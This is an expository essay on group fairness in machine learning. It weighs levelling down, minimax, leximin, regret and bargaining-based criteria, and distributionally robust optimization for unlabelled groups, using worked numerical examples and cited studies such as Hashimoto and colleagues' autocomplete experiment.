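Reducing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The designer first reclassifies some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing those about whom the system is least confident. More of them get follow-up care, but there are also more false alarms. Eventually the false alarms become too harmful to allow more, and a gap still remains. The designer can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but this makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping Black patients.

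Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 is like the first step, because making the majority worse off improves the outcome for the minority. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 is like the second step.

Levelling down happens even when nobody intends it. A rule that requires equal detection rates can be met with rates of 90%, 50% or zero in both groups, so designers choose the most accurate classifier that meets it. Reclassifying a patient loses little accuracy if the classifier was unsure about her. The way to equalize rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change the uncertain cases in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, with small changes to one of them. They add that researchers often report only the gap between groups, which hides any fall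 in performance. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

Philosophers use levelling down to test whether equality is valuable in itself. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is bad in itself that some are worse off than others. If they are right, a disaster that reduced the better-off to everyone else's level would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helped nobody. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, illustrates the objection with a world in which half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make the world more equal, but many people find it abominable to say that this would be better in any way.

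Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several. They can say that Model 3 is more equal than Model 2 but worse overall, so nobody should release it. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply misses the point, because the objection is to counting Model 3's equality in its favour at all. A moral theory that reaches the right verdict can still be implausible if it counts the wrong facts as reasons.

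Temkin accepts that greater equality counts in favour of an outcome even when it benefits nobody, and he disputes the assumption behind the levelling-down objection. That assumption, which he calls the Slogan, is that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. The Slogan conflicts with other views that people hold, although it sounds obvious. Someone who believes that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve may think it bad that the wicked prosper, even if stopping them would benefit nobody. If justice of that kind can matter without being good for anyone, fairness between groups might too.

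Temkin's reply is a reasonable defence of equality as a value, but it does little to justify releasing Model 3. Even if equality matters in itself, the majority's extra errors are a definite harm, and the minority gains nothing from them. Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic, object to how an inequality came about. If a developer recorded too few speakers with minority accents, those speakers have a grievance of this kind, but making the recognizer worse for everyone else does not remedy it.

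Equality may also have good effects. A gap in accuracy might lead people to distrust a service or to feel that its makers do not respect them. To separate such effects from the value of equality itself, Parfit imagines a world divided into two populations that do not know of each other. Either half the people are at a level of 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Anyone who prefers the second world must have a reason other than envy or distrust. Users of a model usually do know about one another, so these effects are a legitimate consideration. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue, however, that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity, and that researchers in the field do not collect the evidence needed to justify levelling down.

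Someone who gives priority to the worst-off cares how badly they fare, not how far they are behind others, and so has no reason to favour Model 3. The argument above therefore doesn't count against caring most about the worst-off. The plain worst-group objective has a milder fault, which is that it neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down.

### Minimax against equal error rates

A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model in the same class that has equal error rates across groups. If the equal model gives every group an error rate of e, its largest group error is e. The minimax model has the smallest largest group error in the class, so no group's error rate under it can exceed e.

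Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, measured how much groups lose when their errors are equalized. On Seoul bicycle rental data grouped by season, equalizing the errors raised the winter and autumn errors to the level of the worst season and changed nothing else. Seasons have no claim to fair treatment, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges.

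Diana and colleagues made their other comparison on the COMPAS dataset of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years. With groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's highest group error was about 0.325 and its lowest about 0.295. The equal-error model's error was 0.38 to 0.39 for every group, so every group did worse, including those with the highest error under the minimax model. They used the same kind of classifier for both methods, which makes the comparison fair, but they measured the errors on the training data, so the difference on new cases could be smaller or larger.

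Their minimax algorithm resembles the training game of Sagawa and colleagues, except that it trains a complete model in each round and returns a random choice among these models. A second algorithm is more useful for the groups whose error is below the maximum. It minimizes the average error while keeping every group's error at or below a ceiling γ. If γ is the lowest ceiling that any model can meet, the algorithm chooses the minimax model with the lowest average error, which is Model 2 in the running example.

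The second algorithm protects the other groups by setting each group's weight to its share of the data plus a penalty. The penalty grows while the group's error is above γ and shrinks while it is below, but it never becomes negative, so a group well below γ still has a weight at least equal to its share. In the example where the majority's risk was t² and the minority's was fixed at 0.30, this algorithm would push t to zero.

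The ceiling is also needed when the groups are restricted to one outcome. For the COMPAS data, a designer might care most about people whom the classifier wrongly predicts will be arrested again. The minimax rule then has a trivial solution, because a classifier that predicts no arrests makes no such errors in any group. Diana and colleagues instead plotted overall error against the highest false-positive rate in any group. That rate was about 0.37 for the model with the lowest overall error. Reducing it to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and reducing it to zero gave 0.44.

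*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) adopts the same tie-break for classifiers whose subjects may change their behaviour to get a better result. It minimizes overall error among models whose worst-group error is within a chosen distance of the lowest possible.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order. It puts average loss first, then reduces the variance of the losses on individual cases as far as possible without raising the average. This order rules out a model that serves everyone equally badly, such as one that predicts 0.5 for every case when the answers are 0 or 1. The method would also choose Model 1 in the running example, because no other model matches its average. In the paper's experiments, the method made regression models noticeably fairer, but usually not classifiers. "Rawlsian"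 is a generous description, because the method helps the worst-off only when doing so does not raise the average loss.

### Leximin

With two groups, once a designer has fixed the larger loss, the only remaining choice is how low the other can go, but with three or more groups, minimax models can differ in whom they help. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) criticize their own earlier use of overall accuracy as a tie-break, asking why a designer who cares about the most disadvantaged should switch to that goal after fixing the error of just one group.

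Their alternative is leximin. Among all the models that minimize the highest group error, the designer keeps those with the smallest second-highest error, then those with the smallest third-highest, and so on. The group with the second- or third-highest error may differ between models. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the same tie-break to a different measure of how well each group does.

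Leximin is difficult to apply to estimated losses because a small mistake in an estimate can greatly change the losses of the groups that are not worst off. Suppose a designer can randomize between two classifiers with any probabilities. The first has errors of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 on three groups, and the second has errors of 0.52, 0 and 0.50. The lowest possible maximum expected error is 0.50, and leximin selects the first classifier because only it achieves this. But if the designer overestimates the lowest maximum as 0.51, she would use each classifier with equal probability under leximin, which gives expected errors of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. Overestimating by 0.01 has lowered the second group's expected error by 0.25 and raised the third group's by the same amount.

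This is a serious difficulty because estimates from small groups can easily be wrong by much more than 0.01. Diana and colleagues respond with an approximate definition that allows a small error at each stage and compares later stages with what is still achievable after the earlier errors. They prove that a model meeting this definition on a large enough sample from every group also comes close to meeting it in the population. Their guarantee makes leximin usable, but a designer cannot use it to determine which of two nearly tied models treats the groups better.

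### How each reading breaks a tie

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and two models are available:

| | First group (60%) | Second group (30%) | Third group (10%) | Expected loss at current shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| Model E | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.165 |

Both models have a largest group risk of 0.30 and are Pareto-efficient, so minimax Pareto fairness doesn't distinguish between them. Breaking the tie by expected loss gives Model D. Leximin gives Model E, because Model E's second-highest group risk is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for Model D.

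On the robustness reading, expected loss is the natural tie-break for an operator whose best forecast is the current group shares. She has already limited her loss under the worst mixture as much as she can, so she may as well do well under the likely one. Her forecast doesn't need to be very precise, because Model D has the lower expected loss whenever the first group is larger than the second, whatever the share of the third.

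An operator with no idea which group will be largest might prefer Model E. If she assumes only that no group will make up more than half the cases, her highest possible expected loss is 0.275 under Model D and 0.225 under Model E. She would then choose the same model as leximin does, but evidence that the first group will remain the largest would change her choice.

That evidence would not change the mind of someone who uses leximin for fairness. She helped the third group first because its members fared worst. Once nothing more can help them, she has the same reason to help the second group next, however large the first group is, because the second group's members face a risk of 0.25 under Model D while the first group's face only 0.05.

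But fairness does not require leximin. For every 1,000 people, choosing Model E over Model D adds 60 errors in the first group and prevents 30 in the second. Someone who gives extra but limited weight to the worse-off would choose Model E only if they counted an error in the second group more than twice as much as one in the first. Someone who follows leximin would choose it even if it lowered the second group's risk by only 0.001.

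Exact ties are rare in trained models, so in practice a designer also has to decide how much extra worst-group loss she would accept in return for other benefits. Suppose a third model has risks of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.305. Its expected loss at the current shares is about 0.085, far below that of the other two. An operator who trusts her forecast even moderately should choose it, since it raises her worst-case loss by 0.005 and lowers her expected loss by at least 0.05. Someone who gives the worst-off group absolute priority has to reject it, because it increases the third group's loss and benefits only people who were already better off.

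## Whether to compare groups by loss, by regret or by relative gain

A group that is hard for any model to serve, like Konti and colleagues' patients with only uninformative tests, can have the largest loss under every model worth considering. The worst-group objective then selects the model with the lowest loss for that group, even if little can be done for it and another group could gain a lot.

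Suppose the lowest loss any available model achieves is 0.30 on group A and 0.05 on group B, but no single model achieves both. A trivial prediction would give both groups a loss of 0.50. The designer must choose between Models X and Y. The table gives each group's loss, its regret (its loss minus the lowest achievable) and the share of the possible reduction from 0.50 that the model achieves for that group.

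| | Loss, A | Loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B | Share, A | Share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Model Y | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Model X has the lower worst loss, 0.32 against 0.34. Model Y has the lower worst regret, 0.05 against 0.20, and the higher smallest share, 0.80 against 0.56. Choosing Model X over Model Y lowers A's loss by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.15.

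### Loss and regret as insurance

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on the minimax rule. Savage's rule, like Wald's, needs no probabilities, but it minimizes an act's largest regret instead of its largest loss. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes this largest regret as the act's maximum distance from optimality. If all the cases turn out to come from group A, the operator will lose at least 0.30 whatever she released, so she may attribute that amount to her circumstances rather than her choice.

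Savage also thought that Wald's rule could lead people to ignore extensive information. In the example, if A's loss were 0.32 under every model, a study that could cut B's loss from 0.25 to 0.10 would leave the worst loss at 0.32. A designer who looked only at the worst loss would see no value in the study, but one who looked at regret would. However, regret may have the same flaw, according to a later argument by Parmigiani noted in *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015).

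A model's regret, like its loss, is never higher on a mixture of groups than on the worst single group. Regret on a mixture is the model's expected loss minus the lowest loss any one model can achieve on that mixture. Since one model has to serve both groups, that lowest loss is at least the weighted average of the lowest losses achievable on each group separately, 0.30 and 0.05. The regret on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the two groups' regrets, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Under Model Y, the operator's regret is at most 0.05 for every mix of cases.

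If B's share of cases is q, the expected loss is 0.32 − 0.07q for Model X and 0.34 − 0.24q for Model Y. Model X has the lower expected loss only if B makes up less than about 12% of cases, and the difference is then at most 0.02. Model X is therefore poor insurance for most operators, but it would suit one who has to stay below a fixed limit, for example because her contract fines her if her error rate exceeds 33%.

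Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply Savage's criterion to the training of models. They give a small example in which noise leads the worst-loss rule to a poor choice. Either 0.3 or 0.6 must serve as the prediction for two distributions, and the loss is the squared error. In the first distribution the right answer is always 0.1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and predicting 0.6 gives losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The regret rule selects 0.3. The worst-loss rule selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the other by 0.21.

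Agarwal and Zhang's training method resembles the group DRO game, except that a distribution's weight rises with its regret instead of its loss. The designer first has to find the best model for each distribution, so the work grows with the number of distributions. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the trained model's regret on every distribution is close to the lowest possible worst-case regret, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. For squared error and a convex class of models, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when a single model does almost as well as possible on every distribution. They also give an example in which training on worst-case loss cannot approach the lowest possible worst-case loss that fast. Regret is easier to estimate because it compares two models on the same cases, so much of the noise cancels.

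### How the benchmark depends on the available models

Adding a model that nobody would release can change which model has the lowest worst regret. Suppose a researcher trains Model Z, which has a loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.90 on group B. The lowest achievable loss on A is now 0.10, so the worst regret rises to 0.22 for Model X and 0.24 for Model Y. The designer switches from Y to X, although neither model has changed. The worst-loss rule selects X with or without Model Z.

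Decision theorists call the violated condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they have recognized this weakness since Savage's original paper. Comparing options in pairs by regret can also produce a cycle. Suppose three models have losses of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) on three groups. If only the first two are available, the worst regret is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the second beats the first. By the same calculation, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A designer who compared each new model only with the current one could therefore return to a model she had already replaced. She can avoid this by fixing the benchmark for each group in advance.

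*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases a regret rule on a weaker condition: adding options can change the choice only if one of them is strictly the best in some state. Adding another model with losses of (0.35, 0.30) would not change the choice, but adding Model Z could, because it is the best for group A.

Agarwal and Zhang give a case where this dependence causes a problem. One model has losses of 0 and 1 on two distributions, a second has 0.50 and 0.90, and a third has slightly more than 0.50 on the first distribution and 0.40 on the second. Regret selects the second model, which is barely better than the third on the first distribution and much worse on the second, because the first model sets an unrealistic benchmark of zero. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the worst-loss rule, which selects the third model, is arguably right here. They suggest that such cases may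 occur when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

Estimating the benchmark is hardest for small groups. A large network can memorize the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, so its lowest training loss on that group is almost zero and regret on the training data is nearly equal to loss. If the designer trains a model on those 56 photographs alone and tests it on new ones, it will probably do badly, making the group look harder than it is and its regret look too small.

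### What a hard-to-serve group can complain about

On the fairness reading, the reason to compare losses is that errors affect people whether or not a better model could have avoided them. Suppose the groups are patients with two illnesses, and the loss is the proportion of cases the model misses. A patient in group A has a 34% chance of a missed diagnosis under Model Y, and it is little comfort to her that no model could have reduced this below 30%. She did nothing to deserve an illness that is hard to detect. Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority will choose Model X, because it lowers her risk slightly.

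The argument for regret is that a group's complaint about the choice of model should depend on how much better another model would have done for it. Group B could complain that its loss is 0.15 higher under Model X than under Model Y, while group A could complain that its loss is only 0.02 higher under Model Y than under Model X. Harsanyi's example of the two patients with pneumonia raises the same issue, since the less fortunate patient would benefit less from the antibiotic. Regret, like Harsanyi's utilitarian rule, takes account of who would benefit more, but unlike that rule it ignores the size of the groups. If B were only 1% of the population, Model X would have the lower average loss, but Model Y would still have the lower worst regret.

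Regret is less attractive as a measure of fairness if the developer made the group hard to serve. Martinez and colleagues separate a group's noise from the loss added by sharing a model, but the noise depends on which inputs the developer collected. If group A consists of speakers whose voices the developer's microphones record poorly, better microphones might reduce A's lowest achievable loss from 0.30 to 0.10. Measuring regret from 0.30 excuses the developer for the 0.20 that better microphones might remove. If regret is measured from 0.10 instead, the regrets are the same as after the discovery of Model Z, and the designer should choose Model X until the better microphones arrive. An operator choosing between finished models for insurance can take the inputs as given, but a developer defending its choice to group A has to consider what it could reasonably have collected.

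### Fair learning as a bargaining problem

*Maximin Relative Improvement* treats the groups as parties negotiating over a model they have to share. Each group wants a low loss. If they fail to agree, they all get a baseline predictor, such as the average outcome in the population. A group's relative improvement under a model is

(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss),

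and the designer chooses the model for which the smallest of these shares is largest. The formula applies only to groups for which some model beats the baseline, since otherwise there is nothing to divide by.

This is the solution to the bargaining problem that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two groups, and under conditions that include a convex loss, it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

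- **Pareto optimality:** the chosen model is Pareto-efficient.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the groups' positions swaps their results.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one group's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choice.
- **Individual monotonicity:** if more models become available, but the baseline and the other group's lowest achievable loss stay the same, a group does not end up worse off.

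This solution gives both groups the same share of their possible improvement. With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four axioms, so the paper weakens the last one and breaks ties by leximin.

Individual monotonicity gives a reason for the choice to depend on Model Z. Once Model Z is available, the smallest share is 0.45 for Model X and 0.40 for Model Y, so the choice switches to X and A's loss falls from 0.34 to 0.32. In a negotiation, A's representatives could argue that their group has more to gain than anyone had realized and should get part of the benefit. The switch is harder to justify to an operator who wants insurance, because she has no such representatives to satisfy.

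Other rules correspond to other bargaining solutions. The paper calls minimizing the worst loss the Rawlsian solution. Minimizing the worst regret is the equal-loss solution, in which groups give up equal amounts compared with their ideal results. The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest absolute gain over the baseline. In the running example both groups start from 0.50, so it agrees with worst loss and selects Model X, whose smallest gain is 0.18, compared with 0.16 for Model Y. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of the gains, so it selects Model Y, where the product is 0.064, compared with 0.045 for Model X. The paper recommends first deciding which axioms matter for the application, and does not claim that one solution is always best.

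Maximizing the smallest relative improvement ensures that no group does worse than the baseline, as long as the baseline is among the available models. The baseline gives each group a 0% share of its possible improvement, so a model that maximizes the smallest share cannot give any group a negative one. Minimizing the worst regret can leave a group worse off than the baseline. One experiment used US census survey data from 2018 to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from their age. Age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the worst regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, with a share of −74%. Maximizing the smallest share gave both groups 57%.

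The regret solution looks worse in percentages than in losses. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers, it is about 10 units for non-white workers. Moving from the regret solution to equal shares improves predictions for white workers by 1.3 units and worsens them for non-white workers by 2.5 units. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally in both groups may prefer the regret solution, unless she thinks white workers are entitled to the baseline.

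The researchers repeated the comparison for all 50 states, grouping workers by sex or by race and using one of four predictors at a time, for a total of 400 cases. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. In the three states they examined closely, the imbalance usually shrank when they used all four predictors together. But in North Dakota, the possible improvement for white workers was still only about a third of that for non-white workers. These results are good evidence that the choice of measure matters on real data, but they cannot show which measure is fairest, since equal shares follow from the formula.

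The choice of baseline also needs a moral defence. In the running example, suppose group A already has a model with a loss of 0.36 while group B still starts from 0.50. A's share becomes 0.67 under Model X and only 0.33 under Model Y, so the designer should choose X, and A's existing advantage has strengthened its claim. If A had started from 0.90, its share under Model Y would rise from 0.80 to 0.93, and it would appear to need less help because it had been treated badly before. *Maximin Relative Improvement* requires a baseline fixed before the negotiation and generally rejects one that is a compromise between the groups, such as a model trained by ERM on everybody's data. A trivial prediction meets this requirement, but the groups never agreed to start from it.

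### Whether equal losses are equally bad

All the fairness arguments so far depend on what a loss means to the people who bear it. A designer who calls group A worse off under Model Y has to assume that a loss of 0.34 for its members is worse than a loss of 0.10 for members of B. If she compares regrets, she has to assume that an extra loss of 0.05 means the same for both groups. Neither assumption follows from using the same loss function for everybody.

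*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes a similar point about medical trials, where researchers conventionally limit the probability of one kind of error to 5% and of another to 10–20%, without considering how much harm each would do. For a choice between two treatments, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) instead measures regret as the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the welfare lost as a result. If one group has a 10% chance of losing two years of life, its regret is 0.2 years. If another has a 30% chance of losing one month, its regret is 0.025 years, so the first group has a much stronger complaint despite its lower error rate.

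The choice between Models X and Y can depend on how much an error harms members of each group. If an error harms a member of B twice as much as a member of A, B's losses double to 0.50 under Model X and 0.20 under Model Y, and the worst-loss rule switches to Y. If an error instead harms a member of A six times as much as a member of B, A's regrets become 0.12 and 0.24, and the regret rule selects X. Relative improvement selects Y in both cases because it is scale-invariant, so the multiplier cancels.

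Scale invariance is an advantage when nobody can say how the groups' losses compare, but otherwise it discards information that matters. If errors kill members of group A and merely inconvenience members of group B, it is hard to see why equal shares of improvement would be fair. Using relative improvement avoids comparing the harms of errors, but only by assuming that a tenth of one group's possible improvement matters as much as a tenth of the other's.

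Robustness to a shift does not require a comparison between people. An operator protecting her own performance needs a common scale for errors on A and B, but she can use what they cost her. If an error on A costs her $10 in refunds and an error on B costs $20, she can double B's losses without knowing which group suffers more. She then has little reason to use relative improvement, because a tenth of the possible improvement is worth $0.20 per case on A and $0.90 on B. She might still use it if a client will compare her results with those of the best specialist model in each market and wants a guaranteed share of the possible improvement.

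The same loss can mean different things under the two readings. In the hospital predictions studied by Pfohl and colleagues, the oldest patients' higher death rate could raise their cross-entropy. A developer paid according to cross-entropy would have good reason to guard against an older mix of patients. But the higher cross-entropy would not show that the model treats older patients worse than younger ones, or that equalizing it would leave the two groups equally well off.

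## Protecting groups that no one has labelled

Most methods described so far need some information about who belongs to which group. The operator of a speech recognizer rarely has it, because she doesn't ask her users about their ethnicity or first language, and she may not know which differences between them will matter. Hashimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 that a designer can still limit every group's risk if she knows a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the population.

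### A bound from the smallest share

If a group's share of the population is *a*, any kind of case can be at most 1/*a* times as common in the group as in the population, because the group's cases are also part of the population. For example, if a fifth of users have a certain accent, no kind of recording can be more than five times as common among them as among all users.

Call this ratio L. It varies from case to case, and its average over the population is 1. The chi-squared divergence of the group from the population is the population average of (L − 1)², which equals the population average of L² minus 1. A case is L times as common in the group, so averaging L² over the population gives the same result as averaging L over the group. Since L never exceeds 1/a, neither does that average, and therefore

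chi-squared divergence ≤ 1/a − 1.

When a is 0.2, the limit is 4, so a designer who guards against every distribution within a divergence of 4 also guards against every group with at least a fifth of the population, whoever its members are. A smaller radius would not always work, because a group whose cases never occur outside the group has a divergence of exactly 1/a − 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius, (1/a − 1)², which is 16 when a is 0.2, because they replace (L − 1)² with its largest possible value instead of averaging it. Their guarantee is valid when a is at most a half, which is always true for the smallest of two or more separate groups, but the uncertainty set is much bigger than necessary. For a group with 5% of the population, their radius is 361, when 19 would be enough.

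The radius affects how pessimistic the designer has to be. For a radius r that is not too large, the highest expected loss in the set is

(average loss) + √r × (standard deviation of the losses).

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, so that the standard deviation is 0.30, and the smallest group has a fifth of the population. That group's error rate can be at most 50%, even if every error falls within it. But a radius of 4 gives a worst-case error rate of 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 = 70%. With a radius of 16, the set includes a distribution made up only of errors, so the worst case is 100%, which gives the designer no information.

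The designer gets the 50% figure by limiting the ratio L itself to 1/a and dropping the divergence. The worst distribution then puts the highest permitted weight on the fraction a of the population with the largest losses, and no weight on the rest. Its expected loss is the average loss over that fraction, which is the CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the largest group risk is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-squared worst case. Someone who knows only the smallest group's share cannot get a tighter bound than the CVaR, because the worst fraction might be a real group. Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless chose the chi-squared version because it was easy to optimize and did better than the other divergences they tried.

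### Which losses count

The chi-squared worst case has an equivalent form, called its dual, that is easier to train on. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η,

where the subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. With a threshold of 0.3, losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.36. Training therefore ignores cases below the threshold and concentrates on the worst ones. The dual of CVaR has the same structure, but it doesn't square the differences, and its constant is 1/a.

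For the divergence as defined above, the constant C is √(1 + r). The formula comes from Duchi and Namkoong (2018). *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a factor of ½ in its definition of the divergence, so its constant is √(1 + 2ρ) for a radius of ρ. Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the ½ but keep the 2, so their printed constant is √(1 + 2(1/a − 1)²). When a is 0.2, this is 5.74, but the constant should be 4.12 for their own radius and 2.24 for the smaller radius of 4. Zhai and colleagues give the consistent version, while Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on harmless Rawlsian fairness repeats the constant Hashimoto and colleagues printed. The error does not invalidate the guarantee, because a larger constant only raises the bound. It may not affect training either, since a designer can tune the threshold directly without using the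 constant.

A more serious problem is that the people with the highest losses may not belong to the group with the highest average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a group with a low average loss can contain a few members with very high losses. If there are as many of these members as there are people in the smallest group, training may concentrate on them rather than on a group with a higher average loss. The bound is tightest when everyone within a group has about the same loss.

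### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues also consider what happens when an operator retrains a model on its own users. People whom the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next model, which may then serve them even worse. They call this disparity amplification. In their model, the number of users in a group changes each round according to

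users next round = (users now × proportion who stay) + new users,

where the proportion who stay falls as the group's risk rises.

Models 1 and 2 from the running example show how this can trap an operator. Suppose 1,000 new users join each group every round, and the proportion of each group that leaves that round equals the group's risk. A group's size stabilizes when departures equal arrivals, at 1,000 divided by its risk. Under Model 1, with risks of 0.10 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, the service ends up with 10,000 majority users and 2,000 minority users, so the minority's share is a sixth. Under Model 2, with risks of 0.20 and 0.30, it ends up with 5,000 majority users and about 3,300 minority users, so the minority's share is 40%.

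Because ERM selects Model 1 only when the minority's share is below a third, each model produces the mix of users that makes ERM select it again. If the service starts with 9,000 majority users and 1,000 minority users, ERM selects Model 1 and never switches, even though equal numbers from both groups keep trying the service. The operator may not notice anything wrong, because average loss can fall as minority users leave. If she had started with equal numbers and kept Model 1, her average loss would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.17 without any improvement in the model.

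Even a model that serves groups equally at first may not continue to do so. Suppose half the users want a prediction of −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared error, and the proportion who stay is e^(−loss). ERM predicts the average, 0, which serves both groups equally. If one group gains a few extra users by chance, the average moves towards the prediction they want. That group then keeps more of its users, and its lead grows by about 10% in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal start is unstable whenever serving one group better makes the other sufficiently worse off.

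Another simulation had two groups that a single classifier could serve well. In most runs of ERM, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the chi-squared method, it stayed at about 80%.

The method can protect a group in later rounds only if the group's share stays above the assumed minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that it will if the group's risk stays low enough, though they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice. For example, suppose half of the new users belong to the minority, at least 10% of each group leaves every round, and the proportion who leave equals the group's risk. A minority that starts above a 20% share will then stay above it if its risk never exceeds 0.25.

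Fairness and robustness support each other here because the unfair treatment causes the shift. In the earlier examples, the operator had to forecast the minority's future share, but her model did not affect it. Here her model changes that share, so today's mix is a poor forecast. Serving the minority better is fairer to its members and also prevents the shift.

But an operator could be content with Model 1. It keeps 12,000 users, compared with about 8,300 under Model 2, and their average loss is lower. Robustness gives her a reason to protect the minority only if she counts the people who left, perhaps because she wants to serve everyone who tries the recognizer. The fairness argument also applies to people who cannot leave, such as patients in a region's only hospital, even though treating them badly causes no shift.

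### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on autocomplete software, which suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that an earlier project had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten simple models that predict each word from the one before it, using ERM and the chi-squared method on each of five different mixes of the dialects.

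Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets each with the help of one of the systems. The researchers assigned each worker tweets in one of the dialects, regardless of which dialect the worker spoke. The workers then rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing. The study had 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect and collected 1,000 responses.

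A live experiment that followed users over time would have been too expensive, so the researchers interpolated between the survey results and used the feedback model to simulate who would stay. In this simulation, the chi-squared method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, but slightly lowered both for the majority.

The survey is reasonable evidence that the training method changed how useful people found the suggestions. It is weaker evidence about retention, because workers who say they would use a system have not yet had to decide whether to keep using it. The workers also may not have spoken the dialect whose speakers they were meant to represent.

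Under the chi-squared method, satisfaction was higher for African-American English than for Standard American English. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss did not capture this difference, so equal losses would not have meant equal satisfaction.

### Neglected people, wrong labels and sabotage

A training case can have a high loss because it comes from a neglected minority, because its recorded answer is wrong, or because an attacker planted it to damage the model. Statisticians usually protect an estimate from bad data by giving less weight to cases that fit poorly, whereas distributionally robust optimization gives those cases more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's cases can easily resemble a minority group, and they leave open whether any method could be fair to unknown groups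 and also resist outliers.

Zhai and colleagues tested this by training networks on 5,049 cases from the COMPAS arrest records. They measured accuracy for four overlapping groups: white people, everyone else, men and women. Both CVaR and the chi-squared method had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training cases with the highest losses under an ERM model, retrained it, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both robust methods became accurate and stable when trained on the remaining cases. When the researchers flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but the robust methods got much worse.

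The label reversals are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. They did not know whether the labels were wrong in the 1,000 cases they removed, a fifth of the data, which could have included people whose behaviour the model failed to predict. They say their procedure might remove good cases and keep bad ones.

Their method, DORO, discards a chosen fraction of cases, those with the highest losses, at every step and applies CVaR or the chi-squared method to the rest. In a batch of 100 cases, a designer might discard the worst 5 and minimize the average loss of the next 19, the worst fifth of the remaining 95. In their experiments on COMPAS, photographs of celebrities and online comments, DORO improved accuracy and stability, and they conclude that it answers the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open.

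That seems too strong. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the DORO algorithm has no guarantee of converging and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. Discarding the examples with the highest losses can also leave a minority unprotected. If the minority makes up 5% of the population and has the highest losses, discarding the worst 5% removes the whole group. If it makes up 20%, discarding the worst 5% could remove the quarter of the group whom the model serves worst.

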